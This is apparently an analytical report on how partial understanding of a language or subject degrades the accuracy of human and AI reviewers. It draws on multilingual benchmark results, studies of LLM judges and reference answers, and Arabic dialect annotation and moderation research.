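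Belebele tests reading comprehension with the same passages and four-option questions in 122 language varieties. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on it, a commercial model that picks from fixed options and doesn't write text. Jev scored 97.2% in English, and its median across all varieties was 91.1%. It reached at least 90% in 71 varieties and fell below 70% in only ten. Its lowest score was 37.4%, in Nigerian Fulfulde, which over 900 questions is still clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

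Jev did fall to the level of guessing, or close to it, on two other tests. When it sorted sentences into seven topics, it scored 91–92% in its best languages but 19.6% in Santali written in the Ol Chiki script, where guessing gives 14%. The test had about 200 sentences per language, so the gap between 19.6% and 14% could be luck. In the other test, AfriXNLI, Jev had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 90.5% in English and between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages, where guessing gives 33.3%. The African results are particularly relevant to oversight because the reviewer of the painkiller message had to do something close to spotting a contradiction. A model that can usually pick the right answer about a passage may still fail to notice that two sentences contradict each other.

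A score near chance doesn't always mean that the model can't understand the language. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion parameters scored about 23–28% in every language, including German and Chinese, on Global-MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The exam was too hard for models of that size. A score can also be below chance. In *TLUE* (2025), Qwen 2.5 scored 87% in its best subject area on Chinese exam questions but only 18% in its best area on a Tibetan exam of the same type. One possible reason is that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which would count as wrong, whereas a random guess would sometimes be right.

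### Distance from English, script and word splitting

Languages that are distant from English often have less text online, so it is hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of having less text. Burkert and colleagues found that the correlation between translation quality and the logarithm of the amount of text was 0.86 among Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the others, so relatedness to English can't account for most of the correlation.

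Distance between languages still makes some difference. Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages and measured how much text these models needed to match a model trained on only one of them. They tested 80 pairings directly and estimated the rest. By their scoring formula, models with 2 billion parameters needed on average about 12% more text in the target language when the other language used the same script, and about 20% more when it used a different one. Larger models showed less interference between languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

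A change of script affects models more on some tasks than on others. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, asked 20 models the same questions ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in other languages. They fitted a line through the origin to the success rates, so a slope of 0.8 means that a model keeps 80% of its source-language success rate in the other languages. For facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia, the average slope was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference for school maths and exam questions. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact requires the model to connect names across languages, while the other questions depend on concepts.

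The way a tokenizer splits words can put some languages at a disadvantage. Before choosing tokens, many tokenizers apply a rule that cuts text into words, and a common version of the rule keeps only letters together. In Nepali, many vowels are signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the computing standard for characters, doesn't class these signs as letters, so the rule cuts words apart at their vowels. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports 4.78 tokens per Nepali word under this rule and 1.58 under a corrected one. Raising the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changes the result under the faulty rule by only 1.7%, so more data can't fix the problem. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 63% use a letters-only rule.

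Splitting words into more tokens makes a model slower and more expensive to use. The effect on accuracy is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models in five subjects. More tokens went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, 24 of which were statistically significant. But languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the lack of text could explain some or all of the effect. Among the 117 varieties that appear in both Belebele and the topic test, Jev's weakest were rare languages written in the Latin script, which its tokenizer presumably handles well. Its lowest topic scores, though, were in rare scripts such as Ol Chiki, N'Ko and Tifinagh. An unfamiliar script probably makes things worse for a language that already has little text, but a model can also fail on a language written in a familiar script.

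### Which abilities fall first

The fairest comparison uses one model and one group of languages. *DeepSEA* (2026) tests models in English and in the languages of Southeast Asia. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 86.5 in English and 86.1 in the low-resource languages on scientific reasoning, 99.2 and 96.4 on maths, and 87.9 and 81.7 on questions about a passage. Reasoning scores may fall less because numbers, formulas and technical terms look similar in many languages, while a question about a passage can depend on any word in the passage.

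Factual recall is even more fragile. A model can recall a fact in one language but not in another, even when both have plenty of text. Accuracy also seems to fall more on expert questions than on school ones. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that reasoning in the question's language instead of English lowers accuracy more on graduate-level science than on school maths.

As languages get rarer, models often fail at writing them before they fail at reading them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed texts through several languages and back, so a model had to write each language as well as read it. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 79.0 on well-covered languages and 27.8 on rare ones. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Magistral-Small-24B reasoned in the user's language in 72% of answers for the best-covered languages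 but only 5% for the least covered. A much smaller model that developers had trained to do this fell only from 99% to 94.5%, so this particular collapse is avoidable.

Translated tests can make these gaps look larger than they are. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored 15–18% lower in French than in English on a school maths test, and traced such gaps partly to bad translations and flawed scoring. Exam questions written in English also tend to be about English-speaking countries. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) notes that 28% of the questions in MMLU, the exam that Global-MMLU translates, require culturally sensitive knowledge. A model may do badly on such questions in Yoruba because its Yoruba training text rarely mentions the subject, even if it can read the question.

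### How far the newest models have flattened the curve

On reasoning tests in widely used languages, the gap has nearly closed. Bajpai and colleagues found that the median slope rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on a corrected version of the maths test, which covers ten languages besides English, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on exam questions in 28 languages. Some of this improvement could come from test questions leaking into training data. They found no similar improvement in recalling facts.

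Translation into rare languages is improving quickly from a low level. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, the average score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models, from 2024, to 0.51 for those released by mid-2026, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for well-covered languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gains depend heavily on the model. In the round-trip tests, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on well-covered languages and 79.4 on rare ones. The next-best model on rare languages scored 64.4. *DeepSEA* also finds that the strongest commercial models perform almost equally well across languages, while the performance of open-weight models drops severely.

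There is much less sign of progress in the rarest languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) found that open models scored 85–90% on Belebele in English and below 32% in Yoruba, so Jev's median of 91.1% suggests that scores in many languages have risen a lot. But on the grammar test, in the 36 languages with the least text, Gemma 4 scored 68.6% before post-training, compared with 66.7% for its predecessor, Gemma 3. After post-training, Gemma 4 scored slightly lower than Gemma 3, at 61.1% against 61.7%.

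## How partial understanding becomes a right or wrong verdict

An overseer has to turn what it has understood into a single decision to pass an output or hold it back. The harm from a gap in understanding depends on the task. One missed word can change the verdict, or it can make no difference because the rest of the text gives the same information. As understanding falls, the same overseer's accuracy can therefore decline gradually on one task and abruptly on another.

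### One claim, every claim or any claim

The simplest case is a stream of short replies, each of which the reviewer either understands or doesn't. If the reviewer understands a share q of them, overall accuracy is a mixture:

A = qA₁ + (1 − q)A₀

Here A₁ is the reviewer's accuracy on replies they understand, and A₀ is their accuracy on the rest. Suppose A₁ is 0.90, since even fluent reviewers make mistakes, and A₀ is 0.55, slightly better than guessing because some bad replies look odd even to someone who can't read them. A reviewer who understands 80% of the replies is right 83% of the time, and one who understands half is right 72.5% of the time. Every ten-point drop in the percentage of replies understood lowers accuracy by 3.5 points.

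This straight line assumes that bad replies are as easy to understand as good ones. If all the dangerous replies concern unusual drugs and fall among the 20% that the reviewer can't follow, the reviewer's overall accuracy may still look good, but their verdicts on the dangerous replies are little better than guesses.

A longer reply might make k separate claims, and the reviewer must understand all of them to confirm that the reply is correct. If the reviewer understands each claim with probability c, independently of the others, the probability of understanding them all is c^k. With ten claims, that probability is 0.60 when c is 0.95, 0.35 when c is 0.90 and 0.11 when c is 0.80.

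In the opposite case, a reply has k separate signs that something is wrong, and noticing any one of them is enough. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − c)^k, which barely falls until comprehension, c, is very low.

| Share understood (q or c) | Accuracy in the mixture | Chance of understanding all ten claims | Chance of noticing at least one of ten clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
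| 95% | 88% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 83% | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 62% | Almost 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 58.5% | Almost 0% | 65% |

When the reviewer needs to understand every claim, the success rate drops fastest near full understanding. Losing the first 1% of understanding eliminates nearly 10% of the successes. The drop is steeper for longer texts. If each reply contains 100 claims, a reviewer who understands 99% of the claims fully understands only 37% of the replies.

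A reviewer who doesn't understand every claim can still guess, so accuracy falls less than c^k does. Replacing q with c^k in the mixture formula gives an accuracy on ten-claim replies of 0.90 at full understanding, and of 0.76, 0.67 and 0.59 when c is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.

Misunderstandings also tend to cluster, since a reviewer who doesn't know the name of a condition may misunderstand several claims about it. In the extreme case, where the reviewer understands either all the claims in a reply or none of them, the chance of understanding everything is c, which is again a straight line. Laufer observed that a learner's unknown words cluster, which suggests that c^k underestimates this chance for most real texts.

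The verdict also depends on what the reviewer does when unsure. Suppose each reply makes ten claims and contains either no errors or one. The reviewer understands 90% of claims and spots any error in a claim they understand. If they hold back every reply they don't fully understand, no errors get through, but only 35% of the good replies do. If they pass every reply in which they see no error, all the good replies get through, along with 10% of the bad ones. As comprehension falls, the share of good replies that the cautious reviewer passes drops steeply, while the share of bad replies that the permissive reviewer passes rises linearly.

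Over many messages like the painkiller one, where the verdict depends on a single syllable, a reviewer's accuracy depends on the share of decisive words they know. That share may be quite different from lexical coverage. For example, a reviewer who knows the drug but almost no Swahili can see that "5,000 mg" is wrong, because digits look the same in both languages. But *mara mbili* (twice) and *mara tatu* (three times) differ by one ordinary word, and a reviewer who doesn't know that word can't tell how often the woman will take the drug.

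### Jumps that come from the scoring

The c^k formula is also central to a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a model gets credit for a long sum only if every digit is right, so if its accuracy on each digit improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same kind of answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked much smoother. More than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Pass marks create apparent thresholds in reading research in much the same way.

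Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on several exam and maths tests until their prediction loss fell below a certain point. The pattern remained when the researchers used continuous scores. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model can give the right answer a steadily higher probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability is also rising. A judge choosing between "pass" and "hold back" could have the same problem.

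All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, since one lethal dose makes a medical reply unsafe even if its other nine claims are correct. But a tester who reports only this score can't tell whether a sharp drop comes from a sudden loss of understanding or from small losses multiplied together. If small losses are multiplying, splitting a long reply into separate claims and giving each to someone who can judge it should help a lot. Shorter pieces won't help a reviewer who has stopped understanding altogether.

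### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured something close to the two accuracies in the mixture formula. Financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the existing MT-Bench test. In one finance question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense for 2023 is $7,875, nine months' share of the total. A response that recorded $3,000, the amount the company paid in 2023, would read just as smoothly as the correct one, and a judge that didn't know the accounting rule would have no reason to object.

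Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators gave each of the 1,200 responses three labels. The annotators marked a response incorrect if any intermediate step was wrong, even if the final answer was right, so a judge had to follow every step to be sure that a response was correct. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

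Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human labels when the judge graded one response at a time, with and without a human-written reference answer. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 version and differ somewhat from the original figures.

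| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with people far less on questions that the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Phi-4's agreement on those questions was about chance level.

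Yi 1.5 looks like an exception, with kappas of 0.23 and 0.18, but its agreement with people was already so low on the questions it could answer that it couldn't drop much further. The gap was also wider with a reworded prompt (0.25 and 0.05) and when Yi chose between two responses (0.31 and 0.13). The margins of error are around 0.1, so the gap in the table is probably small by chance.

These judges could read the questions, since everything was in English, but they lacked the knowledge or skill to work out the answers. A judge that doesn't know a language may have the opposite problem, knowing the accounting rule but not recognising it in the text. The experiment is therefore good evidence about partial understanding of a subject, but only suggestive evidence about partial understanding of a language.

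### How much of the gap comes from knowledge

Other models usually get the questions that a judge can't answer wrong too, so a judge that tends to pass everything will look worse on those questions even if it understands them as well as the others. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found this tendency in all 11 of the judges they tested. On average, the share of responses that a judge passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

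Their first results were similar to those of Krumdick and colleagues. On a set of hard exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the others. F1 combines the share of passed responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that pass. But a judge could get similar scores without reading the responses. If it passed 80% of them at random, its F1 would be 85% when nine in ten were correct and 32% when two in ten were.

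Lin and colleagues then used a partial correlation to control for whether the response was correct. The remaining correlation between answering a question correctly and judging a response to it correctly was weak, below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and test and never above 0.5. They concluded that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

That conclusion seems too strong, because correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes are small even when the effect is large. In the mixture example, the reviewer is right about 90% of the replies they understand and 55% of the others. If they understand half of the replies, the correlation between understanding a reply and judging it correctly is only 0.39. The correlation falls to 0.23 if the accuracies are 85% and 65%, a gap that would matter a great deal in practice. Most of the correlations that Lin and colleagues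 found are compatible with judges depending heavily on what they know.

Krumdick and colleagues' use of kappa also rules out the crudest version of the objection, since a judge that passes responses at random has a kappa of zero on both sets of questions. Kappa still depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, but their other test avoids that problem by always giving the judge one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and asking it to pick the correct one. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. The gap was also large for Llama 3.3 (0.79 and 0.39), Phi-4 (0.67 and −0.08) and Qwen 2.5 (0.65 and 0.21).

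Phi-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. A tie could never match the human label, so Phi-4's negative kappa doesn't show that it preferred wrong answers. The kappa's margin of error also includes zero.

Some of the gap may come from the judges' bias towards their own responses. They were among the models that wrote the responses, and when they graded one response at a time, they wrongly passed their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. When a judge compared two responses, the same bias would help it on questions it had answered correctly and hurt it on the others. This bias is hard to distinguish from lack of knowledge, because a judge that reaches the same wrong answer again will approve a response that gives it.

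Knowledge isn't sufficient either. In *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models solved problems and then chose between two solutions to each. Models that were better at solving were also better at judging, but they chose the wrong solution for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose wrongly for 33.7% of the maths problems it had solved and 44.5% of the graduate-level science problems, where guessing would give 50%. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since a model that picks one of four options at random "solves" a quarter of the questions. The study also found that models solved problems less well when their task was to judge, and that training can correct some of this. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for solving the problem before judging, its average accuracy on four judging tests rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

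In the mixture model, A₁ for machine judges can be well below 1, since a judge may not use the relevant knowledge it has. This makes the line flatter as well as lower, because a judge that makes poor use of its understanding loses less accuracy when that understanding falls.

On some tasks, a judge's knowledge may not predict how well it judges at all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' scores on general tests with how well they judged whether responses were safe, and found that no score consistently predicted this ability. Knowledge of a language, as measured by exam questions in it, did not predict how well a model judged safety in that language. The comparison covered only four languages. Safety verdicts also depend on where the judge draws the line between safe and unsafe, so a model can fully understand a response and still judge it differently than people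 would.

### What a reference answer supplies

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, a human-written reference raised kappa for every judge, mostly on questions the judge had answered wrongly. On those questions, GPT-4o went from 0.16 to 0.81 and Phi-4 from 0.03 to 0.56. The responses were the same with and without the reference, so a different mix of correct and incorrect answers can't explain the improvement. Over all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference (0.63) did better than GPT-4o without one (0.47). Similarly, when Sun and colleagues gave judges the true answer, accuracy rose to around 95% for both strong and weak solvers.

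People benefit in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters without specialised legal training graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They could consult the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

Some of this improvement comes from how researchers produce the labels. Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators the same reference the judges had and told them to treat it as correct, so an error in the reference would push people and judges in the same direction. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a correct answer often simply repeats the reference, which gives the judge another mechanical advantage. On 500 pairs of questions and answers, a judge with the reference had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones) of 0.919. It scored 0.852 with the relevant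 background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. If we take the last two figures as A₁ and A₀, a judge that had the background knowledge for half the pairs would score about 0.75.

Whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues gave the five judges several kinds of reference. Overall kappa was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with one that GPT-4o wrote and people checked, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference for a different question, and only 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Unchecked references are often wrong. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning part of MT-Bench, 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. A reference that the judge writes itself adds little on questions the judge can't answer. When GPT-4o compared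 pairs using its own answer as the reference, its kappa on those questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

Judges don't always follow a reference that they disagree with. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with answers that contradicted what the judges believed, and found that the judges often graded by their own beliefs. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases where this helped, because a judge recognised that a reference was wrong and graded the response correctly. But when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, ignoring the reference can lead to a wrong grade.

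A reference also helps less when many different answers would be acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given one good summary flagged more correct sentences in other summaries as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Incomplete references can also cause problems. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests models on puzzles written by people, Claude Opus 4.8 slightly favoured models from its own family when it judged with an earlier, fragmentary set of references. With clean reference answers, three recent judges agreed closely, with kappas above 0.81.

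With a reference, an overseer who only partly understands the language doesn't need to know the subject, but still has to read well enough to tell whether the reply and the reference mean the same thing. Jev was far worse at this kind of comparison in African languages than in English, and in its weakest African languages it did barely better than guessing. A judge that weak might not notice that a reply contradicts the reference. A reference helps most when its wording is nearly identical to the reply's. A reviewer who doesn't know what *-si-* means could still put *unywe dawa hii* next to *usinywe dawa hii* and see that a syllable is missing, but if the reply says "avoid this medicine" in different words, comparing letters doesn't help.

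### Whether checking is easier than answering

A common objection to worrying about weak overseers is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Search problems are the classic case. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one may require trying a huge number of routes, but checking a proposed route takes a single pass. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between the two abilities is the amount of search required. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether that search can always be avoided.

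*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to reliably score correct responses above incorrect ones while becoming hardly more likely to produce a correct response. Its experiments used a small language model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles.

An overseer with partial comprehension, however, usually lacks part of the text or the knowledge behind it rather than time to search, and checking requires both the text and the knowledge. Someone who can't read one of the place names can't be sure that a route visits every point. Checking answers to the finance questions saved the judges little effort, because it meant redoing most of the calculation, and a judge that got the calculation wrong the first time would probably get it wrong again. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that if the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, choosing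 the answers that pass makes good ones more likely but can't guarantee them.

The benefit of checking also depends on who wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking improved results most on maths and logic. A checker helped more when it came from a different model family than the solver, and it helped less the more similar it was to the solver. This is consistent with similar models making the same mistakes and failing to catch them.

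For plain facts, checking is easier for a different reason. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare it to recognising a name on a list that you couldn't have recalled. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. All the models learned to confirm the facts and reject false versions before they could produce the answers unaided. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither, with more it could check but not answer, and with enough it could usually do both.

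When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to check answers declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher point. For this kind of task, a model that can no longer answer may still be useful for checking answers.

Larger commercial models showed the same pattern on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, a model checking both claims at these rates would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

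But a model that is better at checking than answering may still not be worth using as a checker. Suppose that accepting a wrong score and rejecting a right one are equally bad. If half the proposed scores are wrong, GPT 5.4 makes the correct decision 84% of the time, while accepting every score is correct 50% of the time. If only one in ten is wrong, GPT 5.4 is correct about 81% of the time, while accepting every score is correct 90% of the time. On these figures, the check is worthwhile only if more than about 19% of the proposed scores are wrong.

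Plausible wrong answers are harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". In a test on the American music charts, models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week or so earlier or later. In the experiments with invented facts, after the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one when checking answers. Such a model might tell a patient the current dose of a drug but still approve another model's reply that recommends the old one.

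## Human reviewers who only partly know the language

Most of the direct evidence on people who judge texts they only partly understand comes from Arabic. Educated speakers throughout the Arab world share Modern Standard Arabic, the language of schools and newspapers, but mostly use regional dialects on social media. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, consider Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. Yet researchers and companies often assign posts to Arabic speakers without matching their dialects, so many reviewers judge text they only partly understand.

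### Agreement as sentences become more dialectal

In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) studied 15 datasets of sentences that had been randomly assigned to speakers of various dialects for labelling. A model scored each sentence from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal). The researchers sorted the sentences into ten bands by score and calculated how often all the annotators of a sentence chose the same label. The table covers 12 of the datasets and leaves out the three in which the task was to name the dialect. The slope is the change in the rate of full agreement, in percentage points, as the score goes from 0 to 1 on the best-fitting line.

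| Task | Dataset | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Mawqif | −40.9 | −0.98 |
| Sarcasm | iSarcasm | −32.7 | −0.83 |
| Sarcasm | ArSarcasm-v1 | −24.6 | −0.92 |
| Sentiment | Mawqif | −28.8 | −0.91 |
| Sentiment | ASAD | −25.0 | −0.99 |
| Sentiment | ArSarcasm-v1 | −6.1 | −0.71 |
| Sentiment | ArSAS | −2.1 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Stance on an issue | Mawqif | −22.5 | −0.88 |
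| Offensive language | YouTube comments | −11.8 | −0.92 |
| Offensive language | Deleted Al Jazeera comments | −3.2 | −0.40 (not significant) |
| Offensive language | MPOLD | +10.7 | +0.64 |
| Type of speech act | ArSAS | +6.8 | +0.78 |

Agreement falls significantly in eight of the 12. These eight are not fully independent, since they come from only five collections of posts.

The decline looks gradual. The best evidence is ASAD, a collection of about 100,000 tweets. Even its smallest band has 5,427 tweets, enough for a precise percentage. Agreement in ASAD falls by about 2.5 points from each band to the next, almost exactly in a straight line. Two of Mawqif's three slopes are steeper, but its smallest band has only 57 sentences and a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a sudden drop at its dialectal end would be hard to see. ASAD's straight line is an average, so it could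 also hide sudden drops for individual annotators.

The slopes also exaggerate how much worse each annotator gets, because a single dissenter prevents full agreement. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. They all agree on 73% of sentences. If each is right 80% of the time, they all agree on 52%. A 10-point drop in individual accuracy therefore lowers full agreement by 21 points, about as much as it fell for ArSarcasm-v1's sarcasm labels.

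Keleg and colleagues try to explain only one of the exceptions, ArSAS. Its annotators chose from six types of speech act, but 95% of the posts were either "assertion" or "expression". Annotators may have just judged whether each post was objective or subjective, which is easy to do in a dialect they half know. The deleted Al Jazeera comments may show little decline because 80% of them are offensive, and people can often recognise an insult without following the rest of the comment. Agreement rises in MPOLD, a set of comments on news stories, for no obvious reason.

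The study measures agreement, and annotators can agree on a wrong label. It also doesn't record which dialects the annotators spoke. People tend to use standard Arabic for formal writing and dialect for personal remarks, so some of the decline may occur because personal remarks are harder to classify, even for a native speaker.

### Less accurate, or just stricter?

Bergman and Diab, then researchers at Meta, compared reviewers with and without native knowledge of a dialect. They took about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco marked each post "delete" if it was hateful and "ignore" if it was harmless. Experts with native knowledge of each post's country then labelled the same posts, and the researchers treated the experts' labels as correct.

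The annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. Signal detection analysis showed that they were also significantly more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia. So on less familiar dialects they made more mistakes and were more inclined to delete posts.

Words that look the same in two dialects but differ in meaning could make a reviewer too strict or too lenient. *Yaʿtik al-ʿafya* wishes someone good health in the Levant (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine) but means "go to hell" in Morocco, so a Moroccan reviewer who trusts the familiar meaning will delete a friendly greeting. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco but a type of song in Yemen, so a Yemeni reviewer might see nothing wrong with a Moroccan insult. Such misleading cues could push an overseer's accuracy below chance, but they are probably too rare in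 a whole stream of posts to do that.

The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, because the experts were less consistent on some countries' posts than on others. Two Moroccan experts agreed 92% of the time, but two Egyptian experts agreed only 64%. If all experts in a country are equally reliable and make independent errors, these figures imply that a single expert is right about 96% of the time on Moroccan posts and 76% on Egyptian ones. A reviewer who never made a mistake would then appear to be 76% accurate on Egyptian posts when scored against a single expert's labels. Bergman and Diab had several experts check and settle the labels, which should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

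Bergman and Diab mention two possible explanations for the extra strictness. Reviewers may miss the joke or idiom that makes a post harmless, or they may give people from their own country the benefit of the doubt and be less generous to others. Knowing the dialect better would help reviewers catch jokes and idioms but might not reduce favoritism. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding reviewers from other countries who know Moroccan Arabic well.

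*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) used a more reliable standard of correctness, at least for sarcasm, because the people who wrote the sentences had said whether they meant them sarcastically. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers labelled 1,400 of these sentences, with five labels per sentence. The table gives their F1 scores for identifying sarcastic sentences. The last row is the score that someone who couldn't read Arabic would get by labelling every sentence sarcastic.

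| Annotators' dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11 people) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi, or North African (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Everything called sarcastic | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The last row varies because 39% of the Maghrebi sentences are sarcastic, compared with 6% of the Gulf ones, so annotators can be fairly compared only on the same text. Maghrebi speakers did much better than Egyptians on Maghrebi text. The one Gulf speaker did better than the Egyptians and Maghrebis on Gulf text, but no better than the Levantines. Native speakers had no advantage on Egyptian or Levantine text.

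Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that native speakers should label each dialect, but their results only partly support this. Levantine speakers did as well as Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi text, even though all the Levantines who labelled it had said they didn't know the dialect. With only 102 labels, this could be luck. The results for Egyptian text are more reliable, and they suggest that people can learn enough of a dialect without growing up with it. Egyptian Arabic dominates film and television in the region, and 21 of the 22 annotators said they knew it.

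The annotators also had to name the dialect of each sentence, and many didn't realise that they were reading an unfamiliar one. Egyptian speakers labelled more than half of the sentences in every other dialect as Egyptian, and they recognised Maghrebi only 3% of the time. Some short sentences would be natural in several dialects, so misnaming the dialect doesn't always mean misunderstanding the sentence. But these mistakes weaken Bergman and Diab's recommendation to let annotators pass on posts outside their expertise, because a reviewer who mistakes a Moroccan post for unusual Egyptian has no reason to hand it to someone else.

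### What happened on social media platforms

Content moderators make similar judgments under more pressure. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* reviews how Meta handled posts during the fighting of May 2021. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy BSR after Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent examination. Using Meta's internal data, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Some of these removals led to penalties that made accounts harder to find, and the penalties stayed in place unless the user appealed. Meta also left up harmful Arabic posts, including incitement against Israelis, but BSR notes that failures to remove posts are harder to measure.

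According to BSR, Meta may have wrongly removed posts because they did not reach reviewers who understood Palestinian Arabic, but this is only one possible cause. At the same time, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers to cope. Its rules on dangerous organisations drew on American terrorism law and affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza. Meta also had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, which made it more likely to find and remove Arabic posts. BSR's data cannot show how many of the wrongful removals would still have happened if the reviewers had known the dialect.

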